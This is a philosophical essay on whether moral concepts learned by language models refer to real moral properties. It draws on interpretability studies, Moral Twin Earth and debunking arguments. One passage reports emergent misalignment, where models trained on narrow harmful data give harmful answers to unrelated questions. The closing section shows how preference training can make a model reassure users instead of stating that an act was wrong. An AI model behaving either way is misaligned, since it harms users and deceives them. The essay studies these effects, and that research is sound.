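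If Boyd is right, goodness is projectible much as a disease is. If we knew that a policy takes away workers' control over their lives, we could predict that their health and friendships will suffer too. Researchers can test this without asking anyone what is good. A positive result would show that human goods form a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to sustain one another. It would not show that this cluster is goodness, because harmful arrangements, like the lending practices that kept a group poor, can also sustain themselves.

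### Can better explanations leave out the moral term?

Brian Leiter objected in 2001 that moral explanations do worse than their rivals by the standards scientists use, such as simplicity and the range of facts a theory covers. Psychological and evolutionary theories explain moral judgments along with much else about human behaviour. Adding moral facts complicates these theories without helping them explain more. A similar objection applies to moral explanations of unrest. Suppose a historian has established that the law neglected the peasants' interests, that the peasants had become able to organise and that the army was away. Adding that the law was unjust seems to explain nothing further.

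Some naturalists can reply that an explanation that cites neglected interests already mentions the injustice under another name. They compare moral properties to water, which chemists discovered to be H₂O. An engineer who explains a flood by the movement of H₂O is still explaining it by the movement of water. Other naturalists hold that "goodness" may be the only term we have for the natural property of goodness. Leiter's objection is more serious for them, because an explanation that cites neglected interests would then compete with the moral one.

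Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in 1988 that we would miss some regularities if we gave up moral terms. One of his examples is that honesty tends to produce trust. But a psychologist can define honesty as saying what one believes, without implying that it is good, and still state the regularity. To answer Leiter, a realist needs a prediction that gets worse when we replace "wrong" or "unjust" with a description of what happened and whose interests suffered.

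### What researchers have found in language models

Researchers can look inside a language model for the variables it uses to predict moral language. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five concerns that some psychologists consider basic to morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 models, including seven base models, which learn only by predicting text. For each concern, they wrote or collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios. To find a direction for that concern in a model's internal space, they averaged the model's internal states over these scenarios and subtracted the average over contrasting ones.

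In all 35 combinations of a base model and a concern, the direction separated moral content from breaches of social convention. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so it was sometimes small. Adding a direction to a model's internal state shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, and in 68 of 70 cases the shift was roughly proportional to the amount added. The researchers chose where to intervene in each model partly by how regularly it responded, so this figure somewhat overstates the regularity. The experiment still shows that learning to predict text is enough to produce these directions, and that they can change what a model says about morality. The researchers also take the results to support the view that morality has several distinct parts. That goes further than the evidence, because a model trained on human writing would learn the distinctions people draw whether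 or not morality itself is divided that way.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how such directions relate to one another. The study trained six linear classifiers, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty, mainly on the small model OLMo-2 1B. Each classifier learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral but otherwise similar. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, so they were distinct but shared a component. Six directions for non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013. The shared component appeared early in training, when the average cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.34 within 5,000 steps.

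The theory behind the categories groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity because they bind groups. The model's directions did not follow this division, although with only six directions the test could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects which moral ideas occur in similar contexts in the training text. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the directions, not from counts of the text. The shared component could also reflect the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to have. The tests of whether the model uses these directions did not include random directions for comparison, so the study mostly shows what someone can read from the model.

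In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested whether models have mechanisms specific to moral judgment. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by only a few words. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. In an etiquette pair, a guest either greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs concerned prudence, aesthetics, evidence, or how good a situation was. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

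They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They ran each of 14 models on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In each model, they had already used other phrases to identify ten heads that seemed to be moral. These heads accounted for about as much of the total effect on other normative pairs as on moral pairs. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. In a separate set of 400 scenarios, disabling these heads removed 37–39% of the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

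In one small model, 91 features seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones but mainly responded to the word "morally". An engineer who used them to look for wrongdoing would mostly have found uses of that word. The features' average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced the final word "morally" with "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the final word became "morally".

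The models represented morality as a distinct subject. When Liga and colleagues asked which category a phrase belonged to, the models favoured the one people had chosen 81–92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or swapping the direction for that category weakened moral verdicts by 2–11%. These results are compatible with the separate directions that Yu and colleagues found. A model can represent an act as a moral matter but produce its verdict mostly through mechanisms it also uses for manners and prudence.

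If a model also had a single feature for good and bad behaviour, training it to do one kind of harm might shift its behaviour everywhere. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that different harmful datasets changed models in very similar directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the datasets. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

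When Li and colleagues removed the medical model's own direction, its rate of harmful answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction taken from the insecure-code model, the rate rose to 15.28%. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmful answers were also more common on questions that the original model represented as similar to the harmful examples. These results are evidence against a single mechanism for harmful behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the concept of wrongness, because the study measured how harmful the models' answers were, not how the models judged conduct. A model could learn to give harmful advice without losing its concept of harm, just as the knave understands justice but ignores it.

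### When judgments screen off wrongness

None of these experiments tested whether a moral feature helps predict anything besides what people or models say. To see why this matters, let *W* be whether a practice is wrong, *J* whether most people judge it wrong, and *T* whether an article about it condemns it. *J* screens off *W* from *T* if, once we know *J*, learning *W* gives no further information about *T*:

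*P*(*T* | *J*, *W*) = *P*(*T* | *J*).

Suppose we have data on 1,000 practices, such as ways that employers, schools and prisons treat people. The numbers below are invented, and for now we pretend to know which practices are wrong. The last column counts the practices that leave most of the people they affect in poor health five years later.

| Practice | Number | Article condemns it | Poor health follows |
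|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and people judge it wrong | 360 | 288 (80%) | 216 (60%) |
| Wrong, but people accept it | 40 | 4 (10%) | 24 (60%) |
| Not wrong, but people judge it wrong | 60 | 48 (80%) | 12 (20%) |
| Not wrong, and people accept it | 540 | 54 (10%) | 108 (20%) |

Taken alone, wrongness is a good predictor of the articles, which condemn 73% of the wrong practices and 17% of the others. But if people judge a practice wrong, the chance that an article condemns it is 80% whether or not the practice is wrong. If people accept the practice, the chance is 10% either way. *J* therefore screens off *W* from *T*, meaning that once we know whether people judge a practice wrong, knowing whether it is wrong doesn't improve the prediction.

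We can also measure this by compression. A variable for *J* saves about 0.39 bits per article when we record which articles condemn their subject, and a variable for *W* saves about 0.24 bits. A network that already has a variable for *J* would save no more bits by adding one for *W*.

The two variables disagree about 100 practices, 40 that are wrong but accepted and 60 that people wrongly condemn. For these, the network predicts the articles better by following people's judgments. A feature learned from such text is therefore useful for prediction because it tracks *J*. It may still match *W* for 90% of the practices, but only because people judge that many correctly.

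### Outcomes that depend on treatment

For health, the pattern is reversed. Poor health follows 60% of the wrong practices and 20% of the others, whatever people think of them, so *W* screens off *J*. People's judgments have some predictive value by themselves, but only because they often match *W*. Poor health follows 54% of the practices people condemn and 23% of those they accept. A network trained to predict these outcomes would save about 0.12 bits per practice with a variable for *W*, compared with 0.08 for *J*.

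Real data of this kind could include the growth of children in orphanages, deaths in prisons, or revolts by groups that have only recently become able to organise. Researchers would have to be careful, because opinion can affect these outcomes too. For example, prisoners may suffer more if they know the public approves of their mistreatment.

Ordinary text contains some of this information. Newspapers report strikes and deaths as well as opinions, so representing how people were treated can help a model predict the reports. To find out whether this affects a model's moral features, researchers could train a model only on text written before some date. They could then check whether its moral features are better than the opinions of the time at predicting which practices made people ill. Later text would spoil the test because some writers condemned practices only after learning of the harm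 those practices had done.

Even a clear success would not fully answer Leiter. If we know how much the prisoners ate, how long they worked and how often the guards beat them, learning that the regime was wrong does not help us predict how many will die, so the details of the treatment screen off *W*. A realist can reply that a complete list of molecular motions also screens off temperature, but we don't conclude from this that temperature is unreal.

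This is a fair reply, but temperature is useful because one number does nearly as well as the complete list for many purposes. Wrongness is a poorer summary for predicting health. Breaking a secret promise to a dying friend may be wrong even if it makes nobody ill, and an epidemic can make thousands of people ill without anyone doing wrong. A measure of unmet needs would probably predict illness better. Boyd could welcome that result, since he defines goodness in terms of needs, but someone who thinks wrongness depends on rights or intentions would say the researchers had stopped measuring wrongness.

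### Could wrongness cause the judgments?

Wrongness could still help to produce the text despite the screening-off result. If a clerk at a weather station copies the thermometer's reading into a log, the reading screens off the air temperature from the log, but the temperature still explains what the clerk writes. A realist can likewise say that *W* causes *J* and *J* causes *T*, which is compatible with every number in the table. The text would then be evidence about wrongness. An article condemning a practice would raise the probability that the practice is wrong from 40% to about 74%.

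The same numbers could arise if people just followed custom, and custom happened to match *W* in most cases. To tell these explanations apart, we can check whether judgments change when treatment changes. Sturgeon discussed why the movement against slavery, an ancient practice, arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America. One explanation is that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier forms. If so, worse treatment helped cause harsher judgments, as the realist would expect. Historians have also pointed to religious revival and economic change, so the example is suggestive at best.

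Harman could still reply to a better-documented example, because he agrees that treatment affects judgment and includes the cat's suffering in his own explanation. Nobody can change whether an act is wrong while keeping everything else about it the same, so no experiment can separate the effects of wrongness from the effects of the features that make the act wrong. The realist needs an argument that wrongness consists in those features, and that argument has to come from a theory of what moral words refer to.

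A network also learns from many people's judgments, which gives the realist's view some further support. If people make mistakes independently, representing *W* helps a network predict all their judgments, just as representing the actual weather would help it predict many independent weather reports. But people who grow up in the same society often make the same moral mistakes. If nearly every writer in a slave-owning society accepts slavery, their shared prejudice explains their agreement, and a network will predict their writing best by representing that prejudice.

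## What property would a network's moral concept refer to?

Suppose a feature in a language model becomes active when the model reads about a couple whose neighbours condemn them for marrying across religions. If the feature represents wrongness, the network has made a mistake, because there is nothing wrong with the marriage, but the network is correct if the feature represents what people call wrong. We can't determine which it represents by measuring when it is active. We need a theory of reference, which explains what makes a word or an internal state stand for one thing and not another.

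### One feature, three candidates

The feature could stand for acts that are wrong, acts that people call wrong, or acts that the writer disapproves of. These usually overlap, but not in every passage.

| Passage | Is the act wrong? | Do people there call it wrong? | Does the writer disapprove? | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint about a man who beats his dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Active |
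| A merchant's cheerful account of a slave voyage, written in a port that lives by the trade | Yes | No | No | Inactive |
| The diary of a secret opponent of slavery in the same port | Yes | No | Yes | Inactive |
| A letter defending the couple against their neighbours | No | Yes | No | Active |

The feature matches what people call wrong in all four cases. This doesn't settle what it stands for, because we can always find a better match. Suppose the feature also responds to a savage restaurant review. We want to call this an error, but we could instead say that the feature stands for either acts people call wrong or terrible restaurants, which would make the response correct. If we count everything that activates a state as part of what it represents, the state can never misrepresent anything. This is Fodor's puzzle about the horse in poor light, which he called the disjunction problem.

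A second network whose feature responds to exactly the same passages would not help settle which property the first feature refers to, because the second feature's reference is open for the same reason. Landau and Keren make this point about convergence in general.

Fodor's own solution, which Hambly (2024) explains in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, was to ask which causal links depend on which. A sheep may sometimes make someone think "cow", but it wouldn't if cows didn't cause that thought. Cows would still cause it even if sheep didn't, so the thought means cow. By this test, the moral feature seems to stand for what people call wrong, since wrong acts affect it only through what people write about them. But the test may give wrong answers when applied this way. Cows affect our thoughts only through the light they reflect, so the same reasoning would imply that our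 thoughts about cows are about light.

### What did training select the feature to do?

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, say that what a state represents depends on its function. On the classical versions, a state's function comes from its history, and the state represents whatever it had to track for systems of that kind to behave successfully. A state can therefore misrepresent, because it can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump.

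In the invented data on 1,000 practices, people's judgments predicted which practices the articles condemned, and adding wrongness as a second predictor did not improve the predictions. So if training selected a feature because it predicted such text, the feature's function would be to track people's judgments.

However, selection can distinguish between two properties only if they differed in the training data. If nearly all the writers disapproved of what their communities condemned, a feature would have improved the predictions equally whether it tracked the writers' disapproval or the communities' condemnation. Later training can also change a feature's function. If a company rewards the model for refusing requests that its raters consider wrong, the feature may acquire the function of tracking the raters' opinions. Studying how later parts of the network use the feature could help identify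 such changes.

A standard objection to teleosemantics uses Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. The duplicate behaves just as the person would, but on classical teleosemantics its states represent nothing, because they have no history. The same would be true of a network whose parameters matched those of a trained one by chance. Nicholas Shea accepts this consequence for a newly formed Swampman, but he holds that its states would come to represent things once it had learned from feedback and settled into successful patterns of behaviour. Because Shea allows learning to create functions without biological evolution, his version of the theory can apply to trained networks.

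### From water to goodness

Even if the feature only tracks what people call wrong, their word "wrong" might refer to a real property. Naturalist moral realists have tried to explain how, starting with words like "water".

In 1975, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. People on both planets call their liquid "water", and before modern chemistry they would have described it the same way. Putnam argued that their words still refer to different substances, because each community's use of the word responds to the liquid around it.

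Boyd extended this idea to moral words in 1988. According to his theory of causal regulation, a term refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the term more accurate about that property. He thought that "good" might refer in this way to the cluster of mutually supporting human goods. People can then have many false moral beliefs and still be talking about goodness, provided that experience and argument tend to correct those beliefs. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* mentions Boyd's comparison with Newton's followers, who referred to mass although they were badly wrong about space and time. Similarly, people who defended slavery or the divine right of kings could have been talking about goodness but mistaken about it.

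### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued since 1991 that causal theories give the wrong result for moral words. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness overall, causally regulates the use of "right" on Earth.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use a word "right" when they decide what to do, praise and blame one another, and reason about well-being. But a deontological property regulates their use, such as following a principle that one could will everyone to follow.
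3. If the causal theory is correct, the two words refer to different properties.
4. An Earthling says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it isn't. On the causal theory, both could be speaking the truth.
5. But they seem to disagree, and not just to be using one word for two things.
6. So causal regulation does not determine what "right" refers to.

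Many philosophers conclude that a moral word gets its meaning at least partly from its role in guiding choices and feelings, and that role is the same on both planets. Horgan and Timmons use the argument to defend non-cognitivism, the view that moral words mainly express attitudes or direct behaviour and do not describe anything.

Their argument also threatens theories that do not mention causes. Analytic naturalists hold that "right" refers to whatever property best fits the role that rightness plays in a community's shared moral beliefs. If the two communities' beliefs differ enough, their words will again refer to different properties. Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism in *Moral Kombat* by arguing that people can disagree even when they mean different things by their words, because disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes. For example, the Earthling may want everyone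 to save the five, while the visitor wants everyone to refuse. This explains why they would argue, but it is harder to explain why one must be mistaken if the other is correct, since each could have said something true.

### Can we trust the intuition?

Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that our sense that the two speakers disagree is poor evidence. Knowing how to use "right" lets people communicate and coordinate with speakers of their own language, but it doesn't equip them to judge which similarities with an imaginary language would give two words the same meaning. Mark van Roojen replied that translators make such judgments without relying on this kind of competence. Dowell could answer that we should then ask field linguists, and Hambly would like someone to survey them.

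Other versions of the thought experiment avoid the question by involving only one person. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* describes one in which you wake up in an alien hospital after a spaceship crash. A nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people, and you say it is wrong. She then tells you that you come from a planet where overall happiness regulates moral concepts, and that the crash must have scrambled your moral judgment. If the causal theory were correct, this should settle that pushing him is right, but most of us would not think it did. If she instead told you that XYZ regulates your community's word "water", you would accept that water is XYZ.

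In Sinhababu's other, more disturbing case, ideas about race, sex and class turn out to be the strongest long-run influences on how people use "right", and the last few centuries of moral progress turn out to be a brief exception. The causal theory seems to imply that racism would then be right. A defender of Boyd could reply that prejudice doesn't count because it is a distorting influence. But we can't call an influence distorting unless we already know which property people were trying to track.

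Teleosemantic theories have the same problem. Dowell draws on Millikan's account, in which a concept stands for what it tracked when it performed the function that explains its survival. If the concept of wrongness survived because it helped preserve a hierarchy, it might stand for resisting that hierarchy.

Hambly imagines that Simon unknowingly moves to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". Simon sees James do what he ought to do, remembers John doing what he ought to do on Earth, and concludes that both have done what they ought to do at least once. On the causal theory, Simon's argument is invalid because he has used two different concepts. Hambly finds it very hard to believe that the argument is invalid. Dowell's doubts about disagreement and Elliott and Isserow's account of it don't remove the problem, because neither Hambly's case nor Sinhababu's involves a disagreement.

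### Would the two communities come to agree?

Väyrynen thinks the original argument overlooks Boyd's condition that people's use of a word must give them a way to learn about the property it refers to. If the two communities keep reasoning without bias about what is good and their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property all along, in which case the causal theory agrees with our intuition.

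If the two communities' views never converge, at most one community is approaching the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that the communities must then differ in some important way. "Good" may play different roles in their lives, one community may have started with too many false beliefs, or one may be using unreliable methods. In each case, he says, it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same thing, so the intuition no longer counts against Boyd.

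A critic might suggest that the communities could improve in the same way, by learning to recognise acts that both increase happiness and follow a universal principle, while still disagreeing about everything else. Väyrynen replies that they would disagree even about the acts they both call good. One community would say that such an act would still be good if it followed no universal principle, and the other would deny this.

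His argument is weakest where it depends on how reliable the communities' methods are. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that both communities reason equally well. Each community's methods might be reliable about its own property and unreliable about the other's, and we can't say which has gone wrong until we know which property is goodness. Väyrynen would say that one community might then be studying something other than goodness. The dispute is ultimately about whether two peoples who guide their lives by "good" in the same way, and reason carefully without ever agreeing, still disagree about something. It seems clear to many people that they do.

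Sayre-McCord's *'Good' On Twin Earth* (1997) keeps causal regulation but changes which kinds matter. We defer to chemists about whether two samples are the same liquid, but not to scientists about whether two acts are alike in being good. On this view, moral words refer to moral kinds, which the best moral theory would identify. Acts could belong to the same moral kind even if they differed in every way that interests a scientist. Whether the visitor's word means what ours does depends on whether it responds to what is in fact good.

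This fits how we understand our own moral arguments. Utilitarians call an institution just if its rules promote happiness, and egalitarians call it just if it distributes goods equally, but we think of them as disagreeing about justice. Sayre-McCord admits that the view works only if there is a defensible moral theory to identify the kinds. On this view, someone studying a network could not learn what is good by examining a feature, because they would first need a moral theory to say what the feature referred to.

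### Reference magnetism

Lewis suggested that natural properties are easier to refer to than unnatural ones. Causal theories of reference may need something like this anyway, since everyone who has seen green emeralds has also seen grue ones. Hambly describes how van Roojen, and later Dunaway and McPherson, used this idea to answer Horgan and Timmons. In Dunaway and McPherson's simple version, a word refers to the candidate property with the highest combined score for naturalness and fit with how people use the word.

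Suppose each community's use of its word fits its own property at 0.95 and the other community's property at 0.70, and both properties have a naturalness of 0.2. A third property fits both communities' use at 0.85 and has a naturalness of 0.6. Its fit and naturalness add up to 1.45 in each community, compared with 1.15 for the community's own property. Both words therefore refer to the third property, and the two speakers really disagree. If the third property's naturalness were also 0.2, its total would be 1.05, and each word would refer to its own community's property.

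The answer therefore depends on there being a highly natural property nearby, and on a good way to measure naturalness. Lewis measured a property's naturalness by how short its definition is in terms of basic physics. The definition of "produces the most happiness" might be infinitely long, because creatures with endlessly many physical forms could be happy, and the definitions of rival properties might be no shorter. It is also hard to believe that what we ought to do could depend on the length of a formula in physics.

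Dunaway and McPherson instead judge a property's naturalness by whether credible disciplines, perhaps including ethics, use it. Michael Rubin objects that if a discipline's credibility comes from explaining events, different properties could explain them equally well on the two planets. For example, injustice could help explain unrest on both, even if justice were a Kantian property on one and a utilitarian property on the other. If credibility comes from explaining which acts are right, moral theory selects the property, as it does for Sayre-McCord, and causes matter much less.

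Hambly also worries about communication. If everyone uses a word for one property and listeners understand it that way, it seems strange to say the word refers to a different property just because that property is more natural.

Even a very natural property might give us no reason to act. Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2018 that philosophers who believe in natural properties have not explained why we should prefer to think in terms of them. The same doubt arises in ethics. Suppose the third property turned out to concern something neither community had ever cared about. Both would have learned what "right" refers to, but could reasonably ask why that should affect what they do. A realist might answer that the property gives them reasons to act. But those reasons would then apply whether or not the property was natural.

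### Two networks from two planets

Suppose engineers train one language model only on Earth's texts and another only on texts from Moral Twin Earth. Each model forms a feature for "right" that makes the model more likely to predict praise and less likely to predict blame. The two features classify 9,500 of 10,000 described acts the same way, and in both models the nearest concepts include fairness and duty. A simple mathematical map between the models' internal spaces also turns one feature into the other. By the usual measures, the networks have converged, although they differ on cases such as killing one person to save five.

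The theories of reference give different answers about whether the two features stand for the same property. The table's answers for causal regulation, moral kinds and magnetism are based on the assumption that each feature refers to whatever its community's word refers to.

| Theory | Do the two features refer to the same property? |
|---|---|
| Fodor's dependence test | Probably not; each seems to stand for what its own community calls right |
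| Teleosemantics | Probably not; training selected each to predict a different community's writing |
| Causal regulation, as Horgan and Timmons understand it | No, because different properties regulate the two words |
| Causal regulation, as Väyrynen understands it | Yes, if unbiased reasoning would bring the communities together; otherwise unclear |
| Practical role | Only if the features guide action as the human words do |
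| Moral kinds (Sayre-McCord) | Yes, if both words respond to what the best moral theory counts as one kind |
| Reference magnetism | Yes, if one nearby property is natural enough |

The match between the features shows only that they play similar roles in prediction. This similarity would matter most if a concept's practical role determined what it refers to, because the features would then have at least something relevant in common. But predicting that people will condemn an act is different from being disposed to avoid it. The feature's role would be closer to the role a moral concept plays in humans if engineers built a system that used the feature to choose its own actions.

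Simon's case also has a version for networks. If engineers trained the Earth model further on texts from Moral Twin Earth, a single feature might come to respond to texts from both communities. On the causal theory, the feature's reference would have to shift or divide at some point, even if the feature changed only gradually.

### Do a model's words inherit their reference from ours?

In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words may refer to things because of where its training text came from. Suppose Luke reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats this in a message. He knows nothing else about Peano, but he has still said something false about him, since Gödel proved it. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model may be more like Luke than like the ants,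 because a history of human use connects the name "Peano" in its training data to the man.

If they are correct, and if moral words work the same way, then "right" in the Earth model's output refers to whatever people on Earth use the word to refer to. The dispute about Moral Twin Earth then applies unchanged to the models.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history is not specific enough to determine what it refers to. The history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since Earth had no XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, which was present whenever H₂O was. The same objection applies to "wrong". Many of the acts in that word's history were harmful and unpopular as well as wrong, so the disjunction problem returns. Ostertag adds that Kripke, whose account of names inspired the argument, required each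 speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker had. Whether language models have such intentions is an open question, and some philosophers deny that speakers need them.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, are more sceptical. They accept that the argument has some force for names and natural kind terms such as "water", but point out that "democracy" and "love" do not trace back to an object that someone once named. On their view, such words trace back to concepts in people's minds, and language models lack both the right kind of mind and the ability to intend to refer. "Wrong" seems more like "democracy" than like the name "Peano", although a realist such as Boyd would dispute this.

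Baggio and Murphy also recognise a problem with denying that models' words refer to anything. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, we could not say the model's biography of Peano contained errors. They consider treating the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of our linguistic community.

A word that a model prints could also refer to one property while the feature that led the model to print it represents another. Suppose the model reads about the couple and prints "Their marriage was wrong". If the model's word "wrong" inherits its reference from ours, and ours refers to wrongness, the sentence is false. But the feature may represent only what people call wrong, in which case it represented the neighbours' opinion correctly.

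## Does the way training selects concepts undercut what they tell us?

Even if we knew that a network's moral feature stood for wrongness, the feature might be a poor guide to which acts are wrong. Learning where it came from could give us a reason to distrust it. A debunking argument is meant to give such a reason by explaining how a belief or concept arose without assuming that it is accurate. The best-known examples concern human morality and natural selection.

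### Two arguments from evolution

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which value judgments people make. For example, ancestors who felt they should care for their children left more descendants.
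2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value or that it had something to do with them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our value judgments are probably false unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it had something to do with them, the realist must claim that recognising these truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
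5. That claim is a poor scientific explanation.
6. So realists can't explain how natural selection relates to the truths they believe in.

Street says that trusting an influence unrelated to the truth is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist might answer that careful thought can correct the resulting errors. But we can assess some value judgments only by relying on others, which natural selection has also influenced.

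Street's "adaptive link account" is a simpler alternative to the claim that selection tracked moral truth. On this account, our ancestors benefited from feeling that they should return favours because this led them to do so, which brought them more help. This explanation holds whether or not they really had a reason to return favours. It also explains judgments that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse. However, Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking claim are flawed.

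Richard Joyce's version, also from 2006, is about justification. He imagines discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but you would need to check before relying on the belief again. Joyce's argument can take this form:

1. People make moral judgments largely because a tendency to make them helped our ancestors cooperate.
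2. This explanation does not require any moral judgment to be true.
3. If we can fully explain a belief without assuming that it is true, we need independent evidence to be justified in holding it.
4. We have no independent evidence for our moral beliefs.
5. So our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Street avoids this scepticism by concluding that value depends on our attitudes, which allows many of our value judgments to be true.

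Naturalists can challenge the claim that the explanation leaves out moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Copp's reply that being good just is promoting social cooperation. If so, a tendency to approve of whatever promotes cooperation is a tendency to approve of what is good. Street objects that we would still need to know that goodness consists in promoting cooperation, and that our opinions about this depend on the same evolved attitudes.

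### Putting the loss in place of natural selection

Philosophers have published little that applies these arguments to AI systems, and Dale and Saad call the subject neglected in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They argue that evolutionary debunking makes it harder even to state what it would mean to align an AI system with the right values, and they favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment. They start from the origin of human values, but we can also ask where the network's concepts come from.

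Natural selection and training have an obvious similarity. As If Anyone Builds It's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts it, both are optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Replacing reproductive success with the loss gives this argument:

1. Training kept the network's concept of wrongness because the concept lowered the loss.
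2. Given the same human texts, the concept would have lowered the loss just as much whatever the moral truth.
3. So the network's having the concept is no evidence of moral truth.

The claim about the loss is plausible because people's judgments screen off wrongness from what they write. But the conclusion is too strong. The argument holds the texts fixed, so it shows only that the concept adds no evidence beyond the texts. If the texts are good evidence about morality, a concept that summarises them may be too.

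A language model's concept of a tree is informative about trees, even though training kept it because it lowered the loss. Given the same texts, the concept would have lowered the loss whatever the truth about trees, but people would not have written the same texts if there had been no trees. Foresters would not have recorded the yield of a plantation, and drivers would not have filed insurance claims after hitting an oak.

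Evolution also gives us no reason to distrust what those people wrote. Street contrasts moral truths with truths about fires and predators, which an animal benefits from recognising because a fire can burn it and a predator can eat it. The same is true of trees, since an ancestor who couldn't tell where they were would have bumped into them and missed their fruit. Animals wouldn't benefit from detecting every truth, and Street gives the example of the presence of very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, but we can't explain why people detect trees without mentioning trees.

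So the transposed argument fails for "tree" because trees reliably influence what people write about them. Whether it succeeds for "wrong" depends on whether wrongness similarly influences what people write, which Street, Joyce and their opponents dispute. Training on text adds a step to the argument but doesn't settle that dispute.

### Predicting people and pleasing them

Next-token prediction rewards a network for accurately predicting what people write. A concept that matches human moral judgments lowers the loss because it matches them, so its accuracy is part of why training kept it. Street rejects this kind of tracking account for moral truth, but it works here because the concept tracks human judgment. The way the concept arose therefore gives us reason to trust it as a guide to what people think is wrong. If evolution or prejudice has made people's moral judgments mistaken, the network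 will learn those mistakes too.

The fact that a network "only predicts the next token" is not enough reason to dismiss the concept. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss arguments of this form against attributing minds, rather than moral knowledge, to language models. They point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a network trained to predict text could also learn arithmetic. A debunking explanation must both conflict with the explanation it is meant to replace and be better than it.

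They allow that some debunking explanations do compete. A model's training on human reports of conscious experience plausibly explains why it produces such reports, without assuming that it is conscious. Moral judgments look more like these reports than like arithmetic, because a model could learn to produce them whether or not the people it learned from were right. We can check a model's arithmetic by doing the sum ourselves, but we have no comparable check on its moral judgments that all sides accept.

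Companies usually train a model further on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, and engineers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. A common method assumes that

*P*(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))).

Suppose a man writes that he has been secretly reading his wife's messages. Reply A reassures him, and reply B tells him this was wrong. Raters prefer A 60% of the time because it is kinder, although most would say, if asked, that he had acted wrongly. The gap between the two replies' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

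Engineers next adjust the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this adjustment multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where a smaller β allows larger changes. If the model originally gave A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, it now chooses A about 98% of the time. A network that had only learned to predict replies occurring in a 60:40 ratio would choose A 60% of the time.

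In this example, the reward differs from both what the raters believe and what is true. It also turns a modest preference for kindness into nearly uniform reassurance. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) similarly objects that the raters in this kind of training are usually not experts in ethics and may reward confidence or attractive formatting. She also holds that models absorb evolved human morality from patterns in text. A model trained on text and then on raters' judgments could therefore learn what people think is wrong and then learn not to mention it.

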